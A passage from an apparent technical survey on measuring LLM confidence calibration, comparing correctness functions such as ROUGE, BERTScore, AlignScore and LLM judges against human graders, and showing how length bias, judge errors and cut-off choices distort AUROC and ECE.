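Santilli and colleagues checked the common correctness functions against human graders. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer 150 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, and collected four human verdicts on each of the 450 answers. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If two graders each accept half of the answers and agree on 90 per cent of all answers, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

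| Correctness function | Cut-off for "right" | Kappa with the four people |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| SQuAD F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.1 | 0.45–0.47 |
| SentenceBERT | 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| Prompted LLM judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | none | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person | none | 0.83–0.86 |

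AlignScore is a smaller language model trained on entailment, paraphrase, fact-checking and similar tasks. It and the prompted judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. ROUGE-L recall came next, well ahead of the other overlap and embedding scores. Some of those other scores had zero agreement with people at other commonly used cut-offs. BERTScore's plotted values ranged only from about 0.74 to 0.90, which left little room to distinguish between answers.

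These results favour LLM judges, but the test suited them because the judge and the human graders answered almost the same question. The graders had to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference, accept extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction, and ignore their own knowledge. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, could look facts up and had to reject answers with a false detail. On that standard, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81, and the automatic methods as a whole agreed with people substantially less well.

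*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that an LLM judge agreed with people more than ROUGE did, on 200 answers from a Mistral model. ROUGE failed to flag many answers that people considered false. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the difference would probably be smaller on a random sample.

### Errors that share a cause with the confidence

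Santilli and colleagues argue that poor agreement with people is most dangerous when the errors depend on something that also affects the confidence, rather than being random. They tested this with the seven correctness functions in the table (counting both forms of ROUGE-L as one). Four models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) gave brief, single-sentence answers to questions from the three sets above and from SQuAD.

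The researchers then compared eight methods of estimating uncertainty, which is confidence with the sign reversed:

- the product of the token probabilities
- perplexity, which ranks answers by the length-normalised probability
- the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions
- the entropy of whole sampled answers
- semantic entropy, with and without length normalisation
- two *probes*, small classifiers that predict correctness from the model's internal state, one trained on ROUGE-L labels and the other on an LLM judge's labels

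The ranking of the methods by AUROC changed with the correctness function, in large part because of answer length. ROUGE-L F1 and BERTScore labels had a rank correlation of about −0.5 to −0.7 with the number of tokens in the answer, depending on the cut-off. The correlation was −0.4 to −0.5 for SentenceBERT labels and between −0.1 and 0 for AlignScore, ROUGE-L recall and the judge. Among the confidence scores, the product of token probabilities had a correlation of −0.9 with length. The correlation was −0.7 for the probe trained on ROUGE-L labels and 0 for the one trained on judge labels, so a probe can learn the length bias from its training labels.

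If similarity scores and confidences both fall as answers get longer, they will seem to agree. The product of token probabilities had a correlation of 0.7 with ROUGE-L labels at a cut-off of 0.1, but only 0.1 with the judge's labels. Length-normalised probability had correlations of 0 and 0.2. The product therefore looks much better than length-normalised probability under ROUGE-L, but slightly worse under the judge. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty estimate, did about as well as real methods under word overlap and embeddings, but came last under LLM judges.

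The Australian example shows how extreme this can be. Suppose one method's confidence depends only on the answer's length and another's only on whether the answer is right.

| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-L F1 | Length-based confidence | Accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | Yes | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." | No | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
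| Long reply | Yes | 0.39 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Long reply with Sydney and Canberra swapped | No | 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

When answers are labeled by whether they are actually correct, the length-based method has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the accurate method has a perfect 1. If an answer instead counts as correct when its ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.5, both short answers count as correct and both long ones as incorrect, so the length-based method gets 1 and the accurate method gets 0.5.

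Errors that are independent of the confidence can't do this. Santilli and colleagues prove it by considering whether the answers in each pair that AUROC compares, one labelled right and one labelled wrong, are actually right or wrong. Let r be the share of answers labelled right that are right, and w the share of answers labelled wrong that are wrong.

1. With probability r × w both labels are correct, and the right answer has the higher confidence with probability A, the true AUROC.
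2. With probability (1 − r)(1 − w) both labels are wrong, so the pair is the wrong way round and the chance is 1 − A.
3. Otherwise both answers are really right or both are really wrong, and the chance is one half.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(r + w − 1)

Every method moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so their order stays the same as long as r + w is above 1. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a special case. If each label flips with probability p, and right and wrong answers are equally common, then

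measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p

With balanced classes and labels flipped at random with probability p = 0.1, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 has a measured AUROC of 0.74, and one with 0.70 has 0.66. The better method stays ahead, but the difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so detecting it takes more answers. The loss is larger when the classes are unbalanced. If 90 per cent of answers are right, the same flip rate means that half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROCs drop to about 0.65 and 0.60.

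A similarity score is biased by length if it depends on length among answers that are equally correct. Santilli and colleagues show this for ROUGE-L F1 by plotting the answers that all four people accepted separately from those that all four rejected. A correlation between length and score is not enough to show bias, because models may ramble when they don't know the answer, which would make long answers wrong more often. In the experiments of Ielanskyi and colleagues, answer length was among the three best methods in 31 per cent of cases even when LLM judges supplied the labels.

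Factors other than length may also affect both a model's confidence and its similarity score. Santilli and colleagues note that rare words can make a model less certain and also reduce overlap with the reference. They suggest that vocabulary or writing style might similarly affect both verbalized confidence and an LLM judge's verdict, which would be harder to notice than an effect of length.

### Choosing a favourable score

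If the ranking depends on the correctness function, researchers can make a method look better, deliberately or not, by their choice of function. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much each method could gain by picking the correctness function and settings that most favoured it. They compared the results with a standard, the average result over several LLM judges.

| Method | Among the top three, averaged judges | Among the top three, most favourable function |
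|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the model's most likely answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |

The choice of correctness rule can also affect the comparison between verbalized confidence and token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and switched from a rule that accepts an answer if it contains the reference or is contained in it to one that requires an exact match. In some settings, this changed which kind of confidence looked better.

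Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judges, with different models, prompts and random samples. The evaluator computes the AUROC separately for each judge's labels and then averages the AUROCs. Averaging the labels first would give a different result. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and adding more beyond about ten helped little. All the judge calls for their experiments cost around 40 dollars.

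Averaging helps with disagreement between judges but not with mistakes that they all make. The researchers checked their judges on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify. Very different texts can satisfy the same constraints, so a reference text is a poor guide to correctness. Only the largest judges, with a prompt that presented the reference as an example, ranked the uncertainty methods at all like the program did.

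AlignScore also calls for caution. It agreed well with human judgments in Santilli and colleagues' test, but when Ielanskyi and colleagues used it, it ranked the methods differently from all the other functions. They used its smaller version with default settings and think adjustments might help.

### Where LLM judges err

Judges differ in leniency. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), DeepSeek v3.2 gave scores about 0.12 higher than Gemini 3 Flash to the same outputs. Changing the judge would shift the *signed gap*, the average confidence minus the average score, by about as much, even if the tested model stayed the same. The difference was nearly the same whether or not the outputs came from another DeepSeek model, so the researchers found no sign that DeepSeek v3.2 favoured its own family.

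Other work does find such favouritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. This happens because the models share mistakes, and a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. A reference answer should reduce this problem if the judge follows it rather than its own answer. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes family bias as a judge's overconfidence in answers from related models, and corrects it by adjusting the judge's probabilities for each group of answers. Its tests concern which of two answers people prefer, not whether an answer agrees with a reference.

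Shared mistakes are particularly harmful when the confidence and the verdict come from the same model or related ones. A model tends to assign high confidence to a falsehood it has learned, and a judge that has learned the same falsehood marks the answer correct. This hides overconfidence and raises AUROC. Santilli and colleagues warn of the effect on AUROC, though they expect it to be limited because judges make few errors. In their human-graded sample, the answering model and the judge were both Qwen2.5 models, so the high agreement there may not carry over to unrelated models.

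Judges from different families can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the most confident errors of another type of automatic grader and examined how LLM judges graded the same cases against a rubric. The judges repeated the error in 96 per cent of their verdicts, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the errors had been independent. The sample was selected for errors that graders are unusually likely to make, and the pattern did not hold on one set of essays. But when judges do share an error, a majority vote among them does not correct it.

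### What judge errors do to calibration

Random errors leave the order of methods by AUROC intact, but they do bias ECE. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, analyse graders whose error rates depend only on whether the answer is really right. If a grader accepts right answers with probability b and wrong ones with probability a, then

share accepted at confidence c = a + (b − a) × (true share right at c)

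More answers do not remove this bias, and a majority vote need not remove it either.

The effect can be noticeable even with a good judge. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge agreed with the labels in 95.3 per cent of cases, after a second check removed some disputed answers. It rejected 83 of 980 right answers but accepted only four of 873 wrong ones, so b is 0.915 and a is 0.005. If these rates held at every confidence level, the judge would accept only 82 per cent of a perfectly calibrated model's answers at confidence 0.9, and the model would look overconfident by 8 percentage points. At confidence 0.3, the error would be about 2 points.

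Anyone who knows a and b can reverse the formula:

true share right = (share accepted − a) / (b − a)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two rates from a sample of answers that people have also graded, and uses them to correct a model's measured accuracy. Hanada and Futami apply the correction within each confidence band to get a corrected ECE. They also show how to estimate the rates without true labels, from the pattern of agreement among three or more graders, as long as the graders err independently.

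The approach was tested on several prediction tasks with simulated graders. On census data about income, a classifier had an initial ECE of 0.066. Recalibrating it on the graders' uncorrected labels raised the ECE to 0.092, while recalibrating on corrected labels lowered it to 0.008. The corrected ECE also stayed close to the ECE from reference labels in a test with real human labels for images, where the assumptions may not hold.

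LLM judges could violate both assumptions more seriously. The correction assumes that, among equally correct answers, the judge's error rates do not vary with the model's confidence. This fails when answer length, or a false belief shared by the judge and the model, affects both the judge's errors and the model's confidence. Estimating the error rates from agreement alone also requires judges to make independent errors, and judges that repeat each other's mistakes would appear more accurate than they are. The rates may also differ between the models under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one correction for several models can reverse a comparison between them while the result looks statistically secure. It is safer to have people grade a sample of each model's answers, and to check the judge's error rates separately at high and low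 confidence.

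## Turning similarity into right or wrong with a threshold

ECE and AUROC, as first defined, need right-or-wrong labels rather than similarity scores. Most evaluators therefore choose a threshold t and count an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference is at least t, and as wrong otherwise. Under threshold calibration, a calibrated confidence is the probability that the answer's similarity is at least t.

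### The cut-offs in use

Santilli and colleagues listed the cut-offs used in recent studies of uncertainty. For ROUGE-L F1, some studies use 0.5 and others try a range from 0.1 to 1.0. The list also includes 0.3 for SQuAD F1, 0.5 for AlignScore and 0.9 for SentenceBERT. At least two of the listed values differ from those in the original papers. The list gives 0.5 for the ROUGE-L cut-off of Kuhn and colleagues, whose paper uses 0.3 for its main results. It gives 0.3 for the SQuAD F1 cut-off in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but the paper's text gives 0.5.

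Low cut-offs are still common. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) calls ROUGE-L cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.5 standard practice, and *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) counts any answer that scores above 0.1 as correct.

What such a number demands of an answer depends on how long the two texts are. If the answer has a words, the reference has r words, and their longest common sequence has L words, the formula for ROUGE-L F1 simplifies to

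F1 = 2L / (a + r)

With a one-word reference, a correct answer that contains the word scores 2 / (a + 1), where a is the number of words in the answer. The threshold therefore marks a correct answer wrong if it is too long.

| Cut-off | Longest correct answer that passes, one-word reference |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 word |
| 0.5 | 3 words |
| 0.3 | 5 words |
| 0.1 | 19 words |

"The capital of Australia is Canberra" has six words and scores 0.29 against the reference "Canberra", so it fails at a threshold of 0.3. Longer references can let wrong answers pass. "University of Cambridge" scores 0.67 against "University of Oxford" and passes at 0.5. At 0.1, a single shared word such as "of" is enough to pass if the two texts have fewer than 20 words between them.

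This may be why checks of the same cut-off against human labels disagree so much. Kuhn and colleagues graded 200 answers by hand from each of TriviaQA and CoQA, and found that a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 labelled 96 per cent of the TriviaQA answers and 89 per cent of the CoQA answers correctly. Their model, OPT-30B from 2022, had seen ten short sample answers before each TriviaQA question. With the same cut-off, *The Illusion of Progress* measured an agreement with people of 0.14, compared with 0.72 for an LLM judge, though its sample was weighted towards answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. Answer format also matters. In the same paper, AUROCs based on ROUGE moved closer to those based on the judge when a Llama model was shown five examples of the expected answer style.

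*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses its SQuAD cut-off only for short phrases. Full-sentence answers always had too little overlap with a short reference, so GPT-4 judged them instead. Santilli and colleagues found that the best cut-off for ROUGE-L F1 and SentenceBERT varied between question sets and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were.

### Ten answers, four verdicts

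Suppose a model gives ten answers, all with confidence 0.8, and their similarity scores are 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.65, 0.6, 0.45, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the cut-off changes from row to row:

| Cut-off | Answers that pass | Share right | Signed gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | underconfident |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | calibrated |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.6 | +0.2 | overconfident |
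| 0.9 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.6 | badly overconfident |

All the answers have the same confidence, so ECE here is the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The same set of answers therefore has an ECE of 0.1, 0, 0.2 or 0.6, depending on the threshold.

Raising the cut-off can only lower the share of answers that pass, so it can only raise the signed gap. At a cut-off of 0.2 every answer passes and the gap is −0.2, while above 0.95 none pass and the gap is +0.8. The gap crosses zero somewhere in between, as it does for almost any model whose scores are well spread out. An evaluator who can choose the cut-off can therefore usually find one at which the model's average confidence looks about right.

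The result can also depend on whether a score of exactly 0.3 counts as right. Kuhn and colleagues require a score above 0.3, while other studies require at least 0.3. Under the stricter rule, the ninth answer fails, and the gap in the first row changes from −0.1 to 0.

The average score of the ten answers is 0.6, so the gap for mean calibration is 0.2. This is also the average of the signed gaps over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, by the identity that links mean and threshold calibration. The gap at a cut-off of 0.5 is also 0.2 in this example, but in general it can differ from the gap for mean calibration.

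### When the ranking of methods changes

Huang and colleagues showed in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that AUROC is also sensitive to the cut-off, even though it does not depend on the numerical level of the confidence. Their 2024 experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, now several generations old, on 11,322 TriviaQA questions. They labelled the answers by ROUGE-L at a range of cut-offs and compared six measures: the negative log-likelihood (the negative log of the product of the token probabilities), semantic entropy, verbalized confidence, and three measures of how much the sampled answers differ from each other. The negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other measures at cut-offs below 0.2 and was the best above 0.8. The researchers saw no principled way to choose the cut-off.

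Three answers are enough to produce such a reversal:

| Similarity score | Confidence from method A | Confidence from method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At a cut-off of 0.3, the first two answers count as right. Method B ranks both above the wrong answer and gets an AUROC of 1, while method A ties one of them with the wrong answer and gets 0.75. At a cut-off of 0.9, only the first answer counts as right, and the two scores swap. Method A separates excellent answers from the rest and method B separates failures from the rest, so the cut-off determines which of these abilities AUROC measures.

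Answer length may also have contributed to the reversal on TriviaQA. Under a strict ROUGE-L cut-off, only answers about as short as the reference count as correct, and the product of the token probabilities tends to be higher for short answers.

Changing the cut-off relabels only the answers whose scores lie between the old value and the new one, so its effect depends on how many such answers there are. If 90 per cent of scores are exactly 0 or 1, moving the cut-off between those values relabels at most 10 per cent of answers. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, moving it from 0.3 to 0.5 relabels 20 per cent. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ROUGE-L scores were concentrated near 0 and 1 on TriviaQA, but much less so on Meadow, an open-ended set based on research papers about COVID-19. On Meadow, few answers therefore keep the same label at every reasonable cut-off, and the AUROCs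 depend strongly on which one is chosen. This dependence was one of their reasons for proposing the rank-calibration error, which uses the scores without a cut-off.

Kuhn and colleagues' results show the same contrast between short and long answers. On TriviaQA, replacing the ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 with exact match reduced OPT-30B's accuracy from 50.6 to 39.4 per cent but left the AUROC of semantic entropy at 0.828. On CoQA, which has longer and more varied answers, the same change reduced the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.675, and the method's lead over length-normalised entropy shrank from 0.014 to 0.002. Calibration can change even when the AUROC does not, because an 11-point fall in accuracy raises the signed gap by 11 points if confidence stays the same.

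Rankings sometimes stay the same when the cut-off changes. The method proposed in *Probabilities Are All You Need* came first at every ROUGE-L cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) reports that its method led on 3,000 questions about images under exact match, several ROUGE-L cut-offs and a GPT-4o judge. In *SEFORA* (2026), which scores automatic feedback on student essays, the order of 74 system configurations was the same at all four cut-offs and with no cut-off. Such a sweep is good evidence for the comparison it covers, but it does not show that other comparisons will be as stable, especially if the methods' scores are close.

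### Code summaries with cut-offs from human ratings

A threshold is easier to defend if people's judgments determine it. Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, took this approach with code summaries, the short descriptions that programmers attach to pieces of code. They wanted a confidence score that developers could use to judge whether a generated summary is close enough to what a person would have written.

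They started from an existing set of 210 Java methods (a method is a named block of code), each with a human summary and a generated one. Three people had rated on a four-point scale whether the two were similar. A summary counted as acceptable if its average rating was at least "Agree". The researchers then searched several similarity scores, in steps of 0.01, for the cut-offs that best reproduced these verdicts under three different priorities:

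- **Cautious:** BERTScore of at least 0.89. This accepts as many acceptable summaries as possible while more than 90 per cent of those it accepts are acceptable.
- **Balanced:** BERTScore of at least 0.49. This has the best F1, here the harmonic mean of precision and recall against the human verdicts.
- **Lenient:** SentenceBERT similarity of at least 0.80. This makes as few false acceptances as possible while finding more than 90 per cent of the acceptable summaries.

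For the main experiment they drew 5,000 test items each in Java and Python from a different collection. Three models, all released by early 2024, wrote the summaries after seeing similar examples. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With the balanced cut-off, the results were as follows:

| Language and model | Share right | Raw ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | Skill score after scaling |
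|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, CodeLlama-70b | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Java, DeepSeek-Coder-33b | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Java, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Python, CodeLlama-70b | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Python, DeepSeek-Coder-33b | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Python, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The raw figures are poor. They belong to the history of these models and don't indicate how a current model would do. But the repair works in the same way for any model. *Platt scaling* passes each raw confidence c through an S-shaped logistic curve:

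new confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × c + b)))

The values of a and b are chosen to make the observed labels as likely as possible. With a = 10 and b = −9.5, for example, a raw confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.38 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.18. Virk and colleagues fitted the curve on four fifths of the data and applied it to the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. They never split code from the same repository between the two parts.

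The fall in ECE is less impressive than it looks, because ECE would be near zero even if the raw confidence carried no information. Since b can shift the whole curve, the fitted confidences always average exactly the share of right answers in the data used for fitting. If the raw confidence were uninformative, a would be close to zero and every summary would get about the same confidence, equal to the overall success rate.

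This nearly happened in one of the paper's side experiments. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether its own summary was good and used the probability of the word "True" as the confidence. Of the resulting values, 94 per cent were above 0.9, and Platt scaling moved them all close to the success rate.

The skill scores in the main experiment measure how much information the confidence still carried, as the proportion by which it reduced the mean squared error compared with always reporting the success rate. They ranged from 0.03 to 0.11, a real but small improvement. A user who saw GPT-3.5's scaled confidence for a Python summary learned little more than that about one summary in eight was acceptable.

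Platt scaling also cannot improve the ranking. The curve keeps the summaries in the same order as long as *a* is positive, so AUROC stays the same, and Huang and colleagues point out that rank calibration does not improve either. Virk and colleagues show two summaries with raw confidences of 0.82 and 0.81, only one of which resembles the developer's own. A smooth curve fitted to thousands of summaries will hardly separate them, so better discrimination requires a different raw confidence. Virk and colleagues tried averaging the probabilities of only the first few tokens, because later tokens tend to have very high probabilities whatever the quality of the summary. This significantly reduced the squared error in some settings but not others.

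### The three cut-offs compared

The paper reports results for the other two cut-offs only with a second kind of prompt, which adds facts about the code found by automatic analysis. The balanced results in this table also use that prompt, so they differ slightly from those above. All figures were calculated after Platt scaling, fitted separately for each cut-off.

| Language and model | Share right: cautious, balanced, lenient | Skill score: cautious, balanced, lenient |
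|---|---|---|
| Java, CodeLlama-70b | 0.06, 0.28, 0.25 | 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 |
| Java, DeepSeek-Coder-33b | 0.04, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.35, 0.11, 0.12 |
| Java, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.02, 0.24, 0.20 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.08 |
| Python, CodeLlama-70b | 0.05, 0.26, 0.24 | 0.27, 0.19, 0.18 |
| Python, DeepSeek-Coder-33b | 0.01, 0.23, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.11, 0.10 |
| Python, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.00, 0.14, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.01 |

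ECE was at most 0.05 in all 18 cases because each scaling curve was fitted to the labels from its own cut-off. The low values therefore don't show that the choice of cut-off is unimportant. The raw confidences don't change with the cut-off, so for CodeLlama on Java, moving from the balanced cut-off to the cautious one lowers the share right by 22 points and raises the raw signed gap by the same amount. If a developer read a confidence scaled for one of these cut-offs as the chance of passing the other, it would be wrong by about that much.

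The balanced and lenient cut-offs give similar results even though they use different similarity scores, and the lenient one actually accepts slightly fewer summaries in every row. The cautious cut-off gives much higher skill scores for two of the three models. Virk and colleagues attribute this partly to the very low success rates and partly to the scaled confidence being higher for the few good summaries. Some of this evidence is thin, because a success rate of 0.01 among 5,000 items means about 50 acceptable summaries, and the ECE in that row, 0.02, is larger than the success rate. GPT-3.5 had almost no skill at the cautious cut-off, so a stricter cut-off does not always raise the skill score.

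### Whether a cut-off is justified

The case for a cut-off is that many decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether a developer relies on a summary or reads the code. If people have said what counts as good enough, the cut-off expresses their standard as a score. The three priorities of Virk and colleagues correspond to users with different tolerance for bad summaries.

Choosing the threshold with human labels doesn't make up for a poor similarity score. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), which tests translations of mathematics into formal language, used the BLEU cut-off that agreed best with expert labels. The best F1 for either of two systems was still only 0.44, and no cut-off brought BLEU's agreement with the experts close to that of the paper's own method.

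A fitted cut-off may also not work on new material. *ASSESS* (2025), which compares formal mathematical statements by their structure, found a best cut-off of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.38 on another, where statements with the same meaning varied more in form. The code study uses cut-offs from 210 Java methods for both Java and Python. The ratings date from 2022, before any of the three tested models came out. Nobody rated a sample of the new summaries to check that the cut-offs still matched human judgment.

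Even a well-founded threshold discards information. With a threshold of 0.5, the ten answers in the earlier example become six right and four wrong. An answer that scores 0.6 then counts the same as one that scores 0.95, and 0.45 counts the same as 0.2. This does no harm if the user has only two options, but the labels don't show how much repair a mediocre answer needs.

A more practical danger is that researchers can choose a threshold because it makes a method look good. Ielanskyi and colleagues use the term "correctness-hacking" for choosing a correctness function for this reason. The threshold is the easiest setting to change.

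*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) shows a way to avoid this. Its cut-off decides whether two sampled answers belong to the same group, not whether an answer is correct, but the temptation is the same. The AUROC rose from 0.656 at a cut-off of 0.3 to 0.751 at 0.7. The researchers kept their preset cut-off of 0.5 for the main results, although this lowered the AUROC by 0.027, and also published the results for the other cut-offs.

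The equivalent for calibration is to set the cut-off in advance, using human ratings of the same kind of answer, and to report the signed gap at several other cut-offs too. For the ten answers, that would mean reporting −0.1, +0.2 and +0.6 together, so that readers with a stricter or looser standard can find the gap that applies to them.

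## Why confidence and similarity can lie far apart

An evaluator can avoid choosing a cut-off by testing mean calibration, which compares average confidence directly with average similarity. The two averages can differ even when the model's confidence matches its true success rate, because right answers rarely score 1 and wrong answers rarely score 0.

### Model error and instrument error

Suppose a model's average confidence is 0.85 and its answers have an average similarity of 0.58. The signed gap is 0.27, which looks like serious overconfidence. People then check the answers and find that 70 per cent are right. The gap splits accordingly:

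0.85 − 0.58 = (0.85 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.58) = 0.15 + 0.12

In general,

signed gap = (average confidence − share right) + (share right − average similarity)

The first bracket is the *model error* and the second is the *instrument error*. Here the model is overconfident by 0.15, and the other 0.12 comes from the similarity score. If answers can be partly right, the average grade from careful human graders can replace the share of right answers.

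Changing the similarity score affects only the instrument error, and changing the confidence affects only the model error. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the same observation about classifiers tested on corrupted labels, where the noise affects the accuracy terms in ECE but not the confidence terms.

The two errors can also cancel. If a similarity measure that gives higher scores rated the same answers 0.85 on average, the signed gap would be zero, but the model would still be overconfident by 0.15. ECE is not the sum of the two errors, because it takes absolute values. The signed gap at each confidence level is still their sum, so the measured ECE differs from the true ECE by at most the average absolute instrument error.

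### What a calibrated model's answers score

The instrument error follows a simple formula under two assumptions. One is that the model is calibrated to the truth, so that a share c of its answers with confidence c are right. The other is that right answers average a similarity of m₁ and wrong ones m₀, whatever the confidence. In other words, similarity depends on confidence only through correctness. Then

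E[S | C = c] = c × m₁ + (1 − c) × m₀ = m₀ + (m₁ − m₀)c

If a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9 and 90 of them are right, its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose the right answers have an average similarity to the reference of m₁ = 0.7 and the wrong ones m₀ = 0.3. The average over all 100 answers is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the model looks overconfident by 0.24 even though it is well calibrated.

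Subtracting the formula from c gives the gap at any confidence:

gap = (1 − m₁ + m₀)c − m₀

The table applies this to three pairs of averages. Its last two columns assume that the confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| m₁ | m₀ | Gap at c = 0.1 | Gap at c = 0.5 | Gap at c = 0.9 | Signed gap overall | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.24 | 0 | +0.24 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.13 | +0.15 | +0.43 | +0.15 | 0.21 |
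| 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.76 | −0.40 | −0.04 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

In the top row the gap simplifies to 0.6(c − 0.5). It is positive when confidence is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so the signed gap averages to zero over all answers. ECE averages the absolute gap instead. Evenly spread confidence is 0.25 away from 0.5 on average, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The middle row could describe a strict measure of word overlap, which makes the model look overconfident at most confidence levels. The bottom row could describe an embedding score that gives nearly every answer a high value, which makes the same model look underconfident at almost every level.

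The gap is zero at only one confidence level, c = m₀ / (1 − m₁ + m₀), which is 0.5, 0.29 and 0.94 in the three rows. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the same formula for the point at which the accuracy reported by an LLM judge equals the true accuracy. If a judge accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, it overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75 per cent and understates it when the true accuracy is higher.

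When two models are both calibrated, the more accurate one can therefore have a larger gap and look more overconfident. With the averages in the top row, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always reports 0.9 has a gap of 0.24, while one that is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 0.6 has a gap of 0.06.

In the top row, a model would look perfectly calibrated if its confidence were compressed to 0.3 + 0.4 × (chance of being right). It would give 0.7 to answers that are certainly right and 0.3 to answers that are certainly wrong. This confidence would predict similarity well but would be a poor guide to whether an answer is true, and recalibrating a model on similarity scores will push it in this direction. Hanada and Futami found a similar effect with human image labels. Recalibrating a classifier on those labels cut its ECE from 0.028 to 0.005 when they measured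 it with the same kind of labels, but raised its ECE against the dataset's original labels.

All this assumes that m₁ is above m₀. For the four replies about Australia's capital, ROUGE-L F1 with the full-sentence reference averages 0.34 for the right replies and 0.88 for the wrong ones. With these averages, a calibrated model's similarity would fall from 0.82 at confidence 0.1 to 0.39 at confidence 0.9. Those replies were chosen to be extreme, but they show that even rank calibration can fail.

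### How large m₁ and m₀ are in practice

Right answers can score very low. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about stories. Each question has two correct reference answers, but their average ROUGE-L against each other is only 0.20, and their average embedding similarity is 0.54. If other right answers resemble a reference only as much as the references resemble each other, m₁ is about 0.2 under ROUGE-L, and a model that was always right and always certain would have a signed gap of 0.8. The system's answers averaged 0.16 under ROUGE-L and 0.62 under embedding similarity, so by the embedding measure they were closer to the references than the references were to each other.

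The choice of similarity score can determine whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), the answers of four open models had average ROUGE-L scores of 0.07 to 0.13, but average cosine similarities above 0.99 between RoBERTa embeddings. If any of these models had an average confidence of 0.8, it would look overconfident by about 0.7 under ROUGE-L and underconfident by about 0.19 under cosine similarity.

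When cosine values are this high, m₁ and m₀ can differ very little. Mistral-7B's answers averaged 0.995, and no score can exceed 1, so if half of those answers were wrong, the wrong ones would have to average at least 0.99.

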